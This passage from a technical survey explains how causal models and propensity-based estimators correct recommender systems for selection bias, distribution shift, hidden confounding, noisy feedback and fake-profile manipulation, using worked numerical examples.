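# Causal models for recommender systems facing distribution shift, noisy feedback and manipulation

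## How recommenders learn from user behaviour, and what a causal model adds

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, products or posts an online service shows to each user. It learns to predict how a user would respond to each candidate item from records of past behaviour, such as clicks, plays, purchases and star ratings. These records depend on what the service chose to show, often don't reflect what people wanted, and are sometimes fake. A causal model describes how the records are produced by specifying how each variable depends on its direct causes. Researchers use causal models to work out which patterns in the records would still hold if the service showed different items, or if its users or their circumstances changed.

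### The training loop

The ranking code published by the social network X is a current example of the prediction step. According to PPC Land, it uses a user's engagement history to predict the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each candidate post, from likes, replies and time spent to blocks and reports. It then combines the probabilities into a weighted score.

The textbook version is simpler. In matrix factorisation, which Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, use as their running example, every user and every item gets a short vector of numbers, and the predicted rating is the inner product of the two. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the log, meaning the stored record of responses. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, write the quantity to minimise as

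L = Σ error( f(u, i), r(u, i) ), summed over the logged pairs of user u and item i,

where f is the prediction and r the recorded response. The sum runs over logged pairs only. For most users and most items there is no record at all, and the recommender's whole job is to fill in those blanks.

Zhu and colleagues show how severe this problem can be with a toy case of four users and four films. Two users love horror and hate romance; the other two are the reverse. Each user rates only films in their favourite genre, so every logged rating is five stars. A recommender that predicts five stars for every user-film pair fits this log perfectly but is wrong about half of the sixteen pairs. In a milder version, two of the eight logged ratings are one-star ratings of films in the disliked genre. The same recommender then has a mean squared error of 4 on the log and 8 over all pairs.

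Once the service acts on its predictions, the problem compounds, because users respond to what they see and their responses become the next batch of training data. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, point out that the previous recommender induces most of the interactions that the next one learns from, and that a missing click may mean only that the item never appeared. According to the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), only recommended items receive feedback, so adding that feedback to the test set leaves the same gap in the evaluation also.

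Platforms seldom share data for long enough to let outsiders observe the feedback loop, so most evidence about it comes from simulation. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Their simulated users picked from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, and otherwise from a mix of popular items, old favourites and random unfamiliar ones. The researchers periodically retrained the recommender on these choices. The variety of each person's consumption fell over time under every algorithm, and demand often, though not always, became more concentrated on popular items. Only months earlier, the same group had reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) that the loop broadens what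 individuals buy. The later paper attributes such findings to comparing end states across different levels of reliance on the recommender, instead of following one level over time. Both simulations use a hand-written formula for what people choose without the recommender, and 40% of the options in it are the most popular items. The loop certainly exists, but its size on a real platform remains uncertain.

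### Shift, noise and manipulation

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a recommender was trained on and the data it meets in use. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps going to a fast-food shop because it is close by. A recommender fitted to those visits infers a taste for fast food and keeps recommending it after the person moves to another part of town. The user population can also change, as when a service opens in a new country, and so can users' exposure to items, as when engineers replace the algorithm that fills the front page. Item popularity changes all the time. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) splits datasets from Kwai, Douban and Tencent into ten successive periods each and measures how much the distribution of interactions over items differs between periods. Neighbouring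 periods differed in all three datasets, and the difference from the first period grew over time.

Feedback noise is a mismatch between the recorded response and the user's true preference, as when someone clicks by accident or buys a gift for a person with different tastes. Ratings can also drift towards other users' opinions. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this by randomly altering the scores of comments on a news site. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, and a planted favourable score made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote favourably and raised the final average rating by 25%. Planted negative scores had little lasting effect because other users corrected them. The herding appeared in comments on politics and business but not on economics or IT, so the 25% figure may not apply to film ratings.

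Manipulation differs from noise in that it is deliberate. An uploader may put a sensational title on a dull video to get clicks from people who would not have wanted it, or a seller may register fake users who give the seller's product five stars, which researchers call a fake-profile attack. The intent seldom shows in the recorded data, where a click won by a false title looks exactly like a click made out of interest. Manipulation can also make honest feedback less reliable. In the comment experiment, a single planted vote distorted the honest votes that followed.

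### A graph of one recommendation

A structural causal model, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define it, is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a random term, and the random terms are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect yields a graph without cycles. For a single recommendation, five variables are enough to show the problem:

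```
user, item   →  exposure
user, item   →  response
popularity   →  exposure
popularity   →  response
exposure     →  response
```

Exposure is whether the service shows the item to the user, who can't respond to it otherwise. Zhang, Feng and colleagues use a slightly smaller graph that merges item and exposure into one node. They justify the two arrows out of popularity by arguing that recommenders trained on past interactions show popular items more often, and that many people follow the majority when deciding whether to click on what they see. Popularity is then a confounder, a variable that influences both what a user is shown and how the user responds.

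An invented example shows how a confounder can bias a click rate. Suppose a film is in fashion half of the time, and one type of user clicks on it in 30% of showings while it is in fashion and 10% while it is not. The recommender favours fashionable items, so 90% of the showings happen while the film is in fashion, and the click rate in the log is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. If the service had chosen when to show the film without regard to fashion, the rate would have been 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. The log therefore overstates how often these users would click if the service decided to show them the film, even though every click in it is genuine.

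That question is about an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the point with a web shop that suggests a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases correlate, and the correlation is the same in both directions, but it is owning the laptop that makes people want the rucksack. "Recommending an item to buy constitutes an intervention", they write, and the log alone describes a world without that intervention. The notation for an intervention is the do-operator. Writing do(shown) means setting exposure by hand and deleting every arrow that leads into it, while all the other equations stay as they were. For a given user and item, with z running over levels of popularity, the two quantities are

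- in the log: P(click | shown) = Σ P(click | shown, z) · P(z | shown)
- under intervention: P(click | do(shown)) = Σ P(click | shown, z) · P(z)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The first uses the popularity levels at which the old recommender happened to show the item, and the second uses the levels the item actually passes through. Zhang, Feng and colleagues derive the second line by deleting the arrow from popularity to exposure. This makes the two independent, so P(z | shown) becomes P(z). The other factor keeps its value from the log, because deleting the arrow doesn't change how users respond to what they see. Statisticians call this calculation backdoor adjustment, and it gives the result of an experiment without the need to run it. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) still uses this construction, removing the arrow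 from confounder to treatment.

This adjustment requires a record of every confounder. Suppose a friend's advice leads a user both to look up a film and to enjoy it. The log doesn't include the advice, so there is no z to average over.

Causal effects can also be described without a graph, using potential outcomes. The potential outcome of showing an item to a user is the response that would follow if the service showed it, whether or not it ever did. In the toy case above, the horror fan's potential rating of a romance is one star, though the log doesn't contain it. The ratings there are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a rating being recorded depends on its value. *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions for recovering potential outcomes from a log. Among users and items with the same recorded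 features, exposure must be unrelated to the potential response, which amounts to having no hidden confounder. Every relevant user-item pair must have some chance of being observed (overlap). One user's response must not depend on what the service shows to others, a condition that herding breaks. The first toy log lacks overlap because it has no cross-genre ratings, so even weighting each rating by the inverse of its propensity (its chance of being observed) cannot recover the missing half.

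Wu and colleagues add that nobody can verify these conditions from the log without an experiment or expert knowledge of how the data arose. The same is true of the arrows in a causal graph. Schölkopf and colleagues recall the old finding that countries with more storks have more births. Storks could bring babies, babies could attract storks, or economic development could drive both, and data on storks and births alone fit all three graphs equally well. Choosing a graph for recommendation is also a matter of judgement, and Zhu and colleagues complain that researchers draw different graphs for the same problem.

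### What stays fixed when something else changes

Causal models are expected to be more robust to distribution shift because a mechanism, the equation that produces a variable from its causes, should stay the same when the distribution of those causes changes. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same because the physics is the same. A model trained in Austria to predict temperature from altitude should therefore also work in Switzerland, but a model that predicts altitude from temperature may not, because its formula depends on Austria's mix of altitudes. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist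 Trygve Haavelmo with first showing that prediction from causes remains valid under interventions on other parts of a system.

A recommender built on a model of how user, item, popularity and exposure produce a response should keep working when the mix of users, the popularity of items or the exposure policy changes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues apply this idea by learning a score that multiplies a factor for the match between user and item by one for the item's current popularity. When popularity shifts, they keep the match factor and use forecast popularity in the other.

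Such a predictor still works when other mechanisms change, but fails when the response mechanism itself changes. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms, but even if this is true, the mechanism a recommender depends on could be one of them. Unlike altitude, a user's interests are also not measured directly. Engineers infer them from the log along with everything else, and *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* describes the general problem of recovering causal variables from raw observations as fundamentally underconstrained.

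For each of the three problems, then, it matters whether the response mechanism stays the same. Under distribution shift it often does, though this depends on which variables the graph includes. If the model includes distance to the restaurant, the diner's house move changes an input and leaves the mechanism intact. If the model omits distance, the same move looks like a change of taste, and the predictor fails even though nobody's taste changed. Exposure can cause a similar problem. Wu and colleagues observe that showing an item at the top of the page and showing it further down are different treatments, so a redesign can change what "shown" means. Sometimes tastes do change, and data collected before the change don't reveal it.

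To account for noise, a causal model needs one more variable, the user's true preference, placed between the causes and the recorded response. An accidental click changes the record but not the preference. People may mis-tap at the same rate in every city and season, so a model could predict clicks reliably in every setting and still be wrong about preferences. Correcting for this requires some knowledge of how often, and in which direction, the recorded responses are wrong, which invariance doesn't provide. Herding is easier to handle where the service logs the score a user saw before voting, since that score can be added to the graph as another cause of the response.

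The idea helps least with manipulation. A misleading title need not change how people click, since they keep clicking on sensational titles, but it breaks the link between the title and the content. A model of clicks therefore still works, while a model that predicts satisfaction from titles does not. Fake users are a worse problem because their records do not come from the response mechanism at all. Mixing these records into the training data distorts the estimate of that mechanism even if every real user behaves as before. Fake users also inflate popularity, which changes what real users see and how they respond.

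Research on attacks therefore defines robustness differently. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call a recommender robust if its test performance changes by no more than a set tolerance when someone alters the training data by a bounded amount. Their survey excludes papers purely about bias. In *Causal Learning for Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) match each threat to a causal remedy. For poisoned training data, they name counterfactual augmentation but list no example of anyone using it, and they describe the main existing defences as data-driven.

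### Measuring success

Most tests of a recommender measure how well it ranks items. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Recall@K is the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the top K. NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives each relevant item a credit that shrinks with the logarithm of its position, then divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) recommends measures such as Recall@K and NDCG over AUC where users look only at the top of a list, because AUC counts a mistake at position 900 about as heavily as one at position 2.

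All three measures depend on which items are relevant, and if relevance is judged from held-out clicks, the test data has the same gaps as the training data. Zhu and colleagues add that held-out ratings can contain the same spurious correlations as the training ratings, which makes the score a biased measure of a causal method's performance.

Researchers therefore draw on several other kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof shows that a method gives the right answer if its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold on any actual platform. Semi-synthetic data are real records to which the experimenter adds errors or outcomes with known truth. They allow an exact check of whether a method recovers that truth, but only for the kind of error the experimenter chose. Responses to randomly shown items are free of selection by users and by the system, so they can show whether a method has corrected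 for that selection, but they still include accidental clicks. Splitting data so that training and test sets differ, say in item popularity, tests whether a method still works under that one shift. Studies that ask users what they wanted can show how far clicks differ from preferences, within the limits of what people can report. Attack experiments measure the damage only from attacks that researchers thought to try. Live trials, which divide users at random between two systems, come closest to measuring what matters to a platform, but they measure only what the platform records, and clicks can rise even when users get less of what they wanted.

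## Mathematical guarantees when users see and rate only some items

A recommender faces a distribution shift even if users' tastes never change, because it trains only on user-item pairs with a recorded response but has to score all pairs. If the probability of each pair entering the log is known, a correction with a short proof exists. These probabilities are usually unknown, and most of the research deals with what happens when engineers estimate them incorrectly.

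Suppose that, of a hundred people, fifty like an item and fifty dislike it. Each person who likes it rates it with probability 0.8, and each person who dislikes it rates it with probability 0.2. On average, the log holds 40 likes and 10 dislikes, so 80% of the recorded ratings are favourable, although only half of the people like the item. The ratings are missing not at random, as in the log of horror and romance fans.

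The log alone can't determine the true share, because fifty people left no rating. The share is 40% if none of them like the item and 90% if all of them do, and the log fits everything in that range equally well. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about those fifty people.

### Four estimators

Let N be the number of user-item pairs and e the error a given recommender makes on a pair, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the true rating. The aim is to estimate the average of e over all N pairs. Let o be 1 if the log holds a rating for the pair and 0 if not, and let p be the propensity, the probability that o is 1. A hat marks an estimate, so ê is a guess at the error on a pair whose rating may be missing. The four standard estimators are

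- naive: Σ o·e / Σ o
- imputation: (1/N) Σ [ o·e + (1 − o)·ê ]
- inverse propensity: (1/N) Σ o·e / p̂
- doubly robust: (1/N) Σ [ ê + o·(e − ê) / p̂ ]

The same formulas estimate the share of people who like an item if e is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike.

The naive estimator averages over the recorded pairs, and it can rank two recommenders in the wrong order. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Recommendations as Treatments*, using a semi-synthetic version of the MovieLens film ratings. They filled in the whole rating matrix so that the true errors were known, then hid about 95% of it, making a one-star rating 1/64 as likely to be visible as a four-star rating. One set of predictions was perfect except that it gave five stars to some one-star films. Another instead gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, a much smaller error. The true mean absolute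 errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but the naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173. Inverse propensity estimates, using the known propensities, averaged 0.102 and 0.026.

Imputation fills in missing ratings with a model's predictions. The resulting estimate is right if the predictions are right for the missing user-item pairs, but the model learns from the recorded ones. In the example, a model that applies the log's 80% like rate to the fifty missing ratings adds 40 likes to the 40 on record, so the estimate stays at 80%.

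Inverse propensity weighting counts each recorded response 1/p times. The 40 likes become 40/0.8 = 50 and the 10 dislikes become 10/0.2 = 50, which restores the true 50%. To prove that this works in general, take a single pair. Its error e is a fixed number, and o is 1 with probability p, so

E[ o·e / p ] = p · (e/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = e.

Suppose each observed rating's loss is divided by p̂, the estimate of the probability p that the user-item pair's rating is observed. Summing these weighted losses and dividing by the number of all pairs, observed or not, gives the true average loss in expectation. The proof requires p to be above zero for every pair and p̂ to equal p, but pairs need not enter the log independently of one another. It also assumes that recorded ratings are accurate, because weighting multiplies the loss from a mistaken or fake rating just as it does the loss from an honest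 one.

Weighting by 1/p is the usual correction for a shift between training and target data, in which each example's weight is its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in training. Each of the N user-item pairs makes up 1/N of the target, and its expected share of the log is proportional to p, so its weight is proportional to 1/p. The guarantee covers only the same users and items under the same conditions, so it doesn't extend to next year's users.

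The proof assumes predictions fixed in advance, whereas training chooses from many candidates the predictions with the lowest estimated loss on this particular log. For this case, Schnabel and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true loss of the chosen predictions exceeds their estimated loss by at most a margin that grows with the number of candidates and with the sum of 1/p² over all user-item pairs.

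*Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) proposed combining imputed errors with propensities. The doubly robust estimator starts from the imputed error for every pair and uses the recorded pairs, suitably weighted, to correct it. For one pair, the expected value minus the truth is

ê + p·(e − ê)/p̂ − e = (p/p̂ − 1) · (e − ê).

The bias is a product of two mistakes. If the propensities are right for all pairs the first factor is zero, and if the imputed errors are right for all pairs the second is. In the example the estimates come out as follows:

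| Propensity used | Assumed chance of liking | Estimated share of likers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for fans, 0.2 for others (right) | 0.8 for everyone (wrong) | 50% |
| 0.5 for everyone (wrong) | 1 for fans, 0 for others (right) | 50% |
| 0.5 for everyone (wrong) | 0.8 for everyone (wrong) | 80% |

In the first row, the estimate starts at the 80 imputed likes. Each of the 40 recorded likes adds (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25, and each of the 10 dislikes subtracts 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the total is 80 + 10 − 40 = 50. In the third row the corrections cancel, so the estimate stays at the wrong imputed value.

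In practice, the propensity and imputation models are usually both somewhat wrong. The bias is the product of their errors, so it is small when both errors are small. For example, a 10% error in the propensity ratio and an imputation error of 0.1 give a bias of only 0.01. But the bias can be large when the estimated propensity p̂ is far too small, because the ratio p/p̂ has no upper limit.

### Getting the propensities wrong

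The simplest wrong propensity is the average one, which gives every user-item pair the same weight and so reproduces the naive estimate. Half of the hundred people rated the item, so an engineer who knows nothing else might use 0.5 for everyone. Each recorded rating then counts twice, giving 80 likes and 20 dislikes, and the estimate stays at 80%. The error is easy to miss because the counts correctly add up to a hundred people.

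Weighting with p̂ counts each pair p/p̂ times on average. In this example, a fan counts 1.6 times and everyone else 0.4 times. Underestimating a propensity is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate can make a single pair outweigh all the others, while an overestimate can at worst remove a pair's contribution to the total.

Sometimes the propensities are known exactly. An advertising system that picks its adverts at random with set probabilities can simply log those probabilities. When users choose what to watch and rate, somebody has to estimate them, and Schnabel and colleagues offer two ways. One is Bayes' rule:

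P(rated | like) = P(like | rated) · P(rated) / P(like) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The first two numbers come from the log. The third, the share of the whole population who like the item, is the unknown we are trying to estimate, so it has to come from a small random sample of people asked to rate the item. The other method is a logistic regression that uses recorded features, such as age or whether the shop promoted the item, to predict which user-item pairs will have a rating. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that the features explain everything that links rating an item to liking it. If no recorded feature separates people who like the item from the rest, the regression returns 0.5 for everyone.

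Schnabel and colleagues argue that propensities need only be better than the uniform guess. In their simulations, weighting with estimated propensities never did worse than the naive estimator, even when the propensities were estimated from a very small random sample. This gives their argument only limited support, because they chose which ratings were missing using propensities that depended on the star rating alone, as their Bayes estimator assumes. The simulations therefore tested a correct model fitted to too little data, but not the more worrying case of a model that omits an important variable.

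### Small propensities

Even with correct propensities, the estimate can be too noisy to be useful if some propensities are tiny. When p̂ = p, the variance of a single pair's term o·e/p is e²(1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Suppose the fifty people who dislike the item each rate it with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2. On average one of them leaves a rating, and each rating counts fifty times, so the expected number of dislikes is still correct at 50. But 36% of the time nobody in the group rates the item and the estimate is zero. Otherwise it is 50, 100, 150 or more. The standard deviation is about 49, compared with 14 in the original example.

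A larger log tightens the error bound, but slowly. If user-item pairs enter the log independently, all with the same propensity p, the bound that Schnabel and colleagues prove is proportional to 1/(p√N), where N is the total number of pairs. For a service with ten million pairs and errors between 0 and 1, their formula puts the estimate within 0.009 of the truth with 95% probability if p is 0.05. If p is 0.001, the margin is 0.43, which is too wide to be of much use. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because a page with ten slots can show one item only by leaving out another.

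When p = 0, overlap fails and there are no responses to weight. Wu and colleagues attribute exposure bias to this failure. A recommender that always shows the same top ten items causes overlap to fail, because no other item can get a response.

The crudest remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the lone dislike in the example counts ten times instead of fifty. The standard deviation falls from 49 to 10, but the expected estimate of the number of dislikes also falls, from the correct 50 to 10. The root mean squared error drops from 49 to 41, so clipping helps a little with a hundred people. It hurts with ten thousand, because the random error shrinks relative to the number of people as the log grows, while the bias doesn't. A second bound in Schnabel and colleagues' paper has separate terms for bias and variability,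 and they conclude from this trade-off that overestimating small propensities can be beneficial.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose the original example happens to produce 44 likes and 10 dislikes. Plain weighting gives 55 likes and 50 dislikes among 100 people, which is impossible. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 105, gives 52.4% likers. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, and it always stays within the range of the recorded values. Self-normalisation doesn't correct for missing overlap. If the log contains no dislikes, the estimate is 100% likers. It also doesn't change training when the propensities are fixed, because the denominator is the same for every set of predictions.

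Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, add double robustness to the self-normalised estimator in three steps. They first train an imputation model and take its average error over all pairs, written Ê. They then fit propensities under the constraint

Σ (o/p̂) · (ê − Ê) = 0,

and finally compute the self-normalised estimate with those propensities. The constraint requires the weighted log to have the same average imputed error as the full set of pairs. If the propensities are right, this holds automatically in a large sample, and the method reduces to ordinary self-normalisation. If the imputed errors are right, the weighted average of the recorded errors has to equal Ê, which is then the true average.

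In the example, suppose the imputation model recognises fans but the engineer doesn't know the propensities. The constraint becomes 40/p̂(fans) = 10/p̂(others), which forces the fans' estimated propensity to be four times that of the others. This is the true ratio, so the estimate is 50%. Unlike with the standard doubly robust estimator, bias and variance stay bounded however small the propensities get. They can still be large, however, and the estimator is unbiased only in the limit of a large log. Without overlap, there may be no positive weights that satisfy the constraint, as happens when only fans have rated.

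Another approach keeps the doubly robust formula and improves the imputation instead. The variance depends on (e − ê)²/p̂², so accurate imputation matters most where propensities are small. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) uses the variance formula to design an estimator that has lower variance and the same double robustness.

### Hidden confounders

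Everything so far assumes that recorded data is enough, in principle, to work out the propensities. Suppose the service records age and region but not who is a fan, and fans are equally common in every age group and region. Being a fan is then a hidden confounder. The best possible model gives everyone a propensity of 0.5, which is correct on average within each group because half the people of every age and region rate the item.

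Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis*, call this the nominal propensity. The true propensity is the probability given the recorded and the hidden variables together, here 0.8 or 0.2. They prove that the inverse propensity and doubly robust estimators are both biased when they use perfectly accurate nominal propensities, and unbiased with the true ones. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, give the size of the bias. For inverse propensity weighting it is

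Cov( (o − p)/p , e ), with p the nominal propensity.

In the example, (o − p)/p averages +0.6 among fans and −0.6 among the others. Its covariance with liking the item is 0.3, which equals the gap between 80% and 50%.

Double robustness does not prevent this error. An accurate imputation model that uses only age and region predicts a 0.5 chance that each user likes the item. The doubly robust estimate is then 50 likes, plus 40 from the recorded likes, minus 10 from the recorded dislikes, which is 80 again. The estimate is off by 30 points even though both models are as accurate as the recorded features allow.

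More data of the same kind won't help either. According to *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023), an unbiased estimate is generally impossible without additional information related to the hidden confounder. The methods below use such information or provide a weaker guarantee.

### Bounding the damage

Ding and colleagues' method, the Robust Deconfounder, assumes that hidden confounders can move the propensity only so far. The odds of a rating are p/(1 − p), and the true odds must lie within a factor Γ of the nominal odds. This confines the correct weight for each pair, one divided by its true propensity, to the interval

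from 1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ to 1 + (1/p − 1)·Γ.

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding and the interval shrinks to 1/p.

In the example, the nominal odds are 1, the fans' true odds are 4 and the others' are 1/4, so the assumption holds if Γ is at least 4. With Γ = 4, the weights lie between 1.25 and 5. If the weighted counts must also add up to 100 people, the share of likers is between 50% and 87.5%. An engineer who chose Γ = 2 would get a narrower range from the same log, 70% to 85%, which excludes the true share. Li, Xiao and colleagues object that no data can verify the bound, and *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) says that the effectiveness of such methods depends on it. Ding and colleagues themselves leave estimating Γ to future work.

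The Robust Deconfounder trains a recommender by minimising the loss under the worst weights in the interval. If Γ is large enough, then in a large log the true loss is no higher than this worst-case loss. A low worst-case loss needn't mean a good recommender, though. Suppose a recommender predicts an 80% chance of liking for everyone. In the example, its true squared loss is 0.34, its loss under nominal weighting is 0.16, and its worst-case loss with Γ = 4 is 0.40, so the guarantee holds. Predicting 50% for everyone is better, with a true loss of 0.25, but its worst-case loss is 0.625, so training stays at 80%. This happens because squared errors are never negative, so the worst case gives every recorded rating its maximum weight, and here the maximum is the same for all of them. In a real log the maxima differ, and the method shifts extra weight towards rarely recorded pairs.

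A second version compares the new recommender with an existing one and minimises the worst-case difference between their losses. If that difference is below zero, the new recommender is better under every weighting in the interval. Ding and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it then also has the lower true loss, which they call the "no-harm" property. This is a sensible requirement for replacing a working system, but it may leave the system unchanged. In the example, if the existing recommender predicts 80%, no other uniform prediction is better under all the permitted weights, so the method keeps 80%.

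A single Γ for all pairs is too simple, since a service knows far more about some users than about others. *PUID* (Li, 2026), one of the newest methods for hidden confounding, gives each pair its own bound. It measures how much the recorded user and item features reduce the uncertainty (entropy) about whether a pair has a rating, and assumes that hidden features of a user or item contribute in proportion to the recorded ones. This makes the bound computable from the log, but the assumption is hard to defend. *PUID* argues that hidden confounding should be weak for pairs whose exposure the recorded features predict well, yet its formula sets Γ to a weighted sum of the information those features provide, so Γ is largest for those pairs. In the example, the recorded features provide no information, so the formula gives Γ = 0 and the interval is undefined, even though hidden confounding is severe.

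Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, address a different problem, which is that public datasets often record clicks but not which items the service showed. If 10% of a group click on an item, the service may have shown it to 20% of the group, half of whom were interested, or to 50%, a fifth of whom were interested. A common solution is to assume that the probability of a click is the probability of exposure times the probability of interest. Xu and colleagues point out that this requires interest to be independent of exposure given the recorded features, which is again the assumption of no hidden confounders.

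Their alternative is a game between two models. One is the recommender f. The other proposes exposure probabilities q̂ that make f look as bad as possible, and pays a penalty for straying from the real exposure mechanism q₀:

minimise over f, maximise over q̂: E[ error / q̂ ] − α · W(q̂, q₀).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and α sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The Robust Deconfounder limits the error for each user-item pair, whereas this method limits the total error, so the propensities can be badly wrong for a few pairs if they are nearly right for the rest. The guarantee holds only if all propensities exceed some positive minimum and the real mechanism lies within the chosen distance. Measuring the distance requires some knowledge of q₀, which Xu and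 colleagues get from the recommender that was running when the log was collected. An engineer at the company may have that knowledge, but an outsider with a public dataset has to guess.

### Going round the confounder

Front-door adjustment tries to recover the causal effect itself, rather than a bound on it, without measuring the confounder. It uses a mediator, a variable through which the item affects the response. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding Effects for Causal Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of product quality, which a shop can't observe and which raises both prices and ratings. A recommender trained on the log learns that expensive products earn good ratings and recommends too many of them. The paper's mediators are the match between user and item features, and the click that has to come before a purchase or a like.

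The calculation has two parts. The first is how the item affects the mediator, which the log shows directly if the confounder doesn't touch the mediator. The second is how the mediator affects the like. Here the confounder does interfere, but only by way of the item, so it is enough to compare cases with the same item and then average over items. For user u, item i and mediator m, the result is

P(like | u, do(i)) = Σₘ P(m | u, i) · Σⱼ P(like | u, j, m) · P(j), where j runs over all items.

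Front-door adjustment requires three conditions. The item must affect the like only through the mediator, no hidden variable may influence both item and mediator, and none may influence both mediator and like except by way of the item. The third condition looks doubtful when the mediator is a click. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues mention the COVID-19 pandemic as a hidden confounder that put face masks into videos and also drew viewers to videos about the epidemic. News that draws viewers will surely affect both what they click on and what they like, so the formula no longer holds. Ding and colleagues avoided front-door adjustment for this kind of reason, saying a convincing mediator is difficult to find.

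In *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021) instead use the item's inherent features as the mediator, such as a laptop's colour, brand and memory. The weather or a user's mood can't change these, so the mediator is less exposed to confounding. They exclude features such as sales rank, which depend on what users do. But the formula also needs every combination of item and mediator to have some chance of occurring, and a given laptop never occurs with the features of a different one, so a fitted model has to supply the response for combinations that don't exist. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues have the same problem because the user and the item determine their matched features. They assume that the probability of a like is the product of one factor for user and mediator and another for user and item. The sum over items then becomes a constant for each user and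 drops out of the ranking, but the method now depends on an assumption about the shape of the response instead of an overlap condition.

A proxy, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden confounder, is another source of information. An earlier method, the Deconfounder, uses no proxy and instead infers a substitute for the confounder from which items each user has seen. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* shows with an example that this doesn't uniquely determine users' preferences, and adds proxies such as recorded user features. A proxy has to carry enough information about the confounder to distinguish between the explanations that fit the log. If the confounder is income, for example, a user's age may or may not be informative enough.

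### Asking a few people at random

The most direct remedy is to collect some ratings for randomly chosen items. In the example, asking twenty randomly chosen people gives an estimate centred on the true 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise but good enough to show that 80% is wrong, and it needs no assumption about fans.

Random ratings are too scarce to train a whole recommender on, so they have to be combined with the log. Several methods use them to tune the propensity and imputation models. Li, Xiao and colleagues show that this can leave a bias, because if both models use only the recorded features, there may be no setting of their parameters that gives the true loss. Their method gives each user-item pair an extra weight and requires the reweighted loss on the log to equal the average loss on the random ratings. Among the weights that satisfy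 this, it looks for the most even ones, so that no single rating dominates. *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the random ratings to correct the propensities and imputed errors directly while training the recommender.

Matching one average does not ensure that the correction is right for every user-item pair. In the example, only one number was missing, and twenty people were enough to estimate it roughly. A real service would need such a number for every kind of user and item. With millions of weights and only one equation, very different corrections satisfy the constraint. The evenness rule chooses one for statistical convenience, and that correction is not guaranteed to remove the confounding for horror films or new users.

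Collecting random ratings also means showing users items they don't want, so services collect few of them. The randomisation covers only which items people see. Wu and colleagues note that random assignment removes confounding, whether or not the confounders are observed, but can't correct for a sample that differs from the target population. If only the keenest users agree to rate random songs, their ratings are a fair guide to what keen users think of the catalogue, but the propensities of everyone else remain unknown.

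## Correcting wrong clicks and ratings when the error rates are unknown

Propensity weighting corrects for missing ratings but keeps any errors in the recorded ones. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats a recorded rating as an error-prone measurement of a true preference and corrects for both the errors and selective observation. The correction is exact if engineers know how often the records are wrong. They usually don't, and estimating the error rates from the log requires assumptions that are hard to defend on a real service.

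### Two error rates

The method handles responses with two values, such as like and dislike, and describes the errors with two numbers:

- the false negative rate, FN, is the probability that the log shows a dislike when the user truly likes the item
- the false positive rate, FP, is the probability that the log shows a like when the user truly dislikes it

Both rates are the same for every user and item, and together they come to less than one. A recorded like is either a true like that came through correctly or a true dislike that got flipped, so

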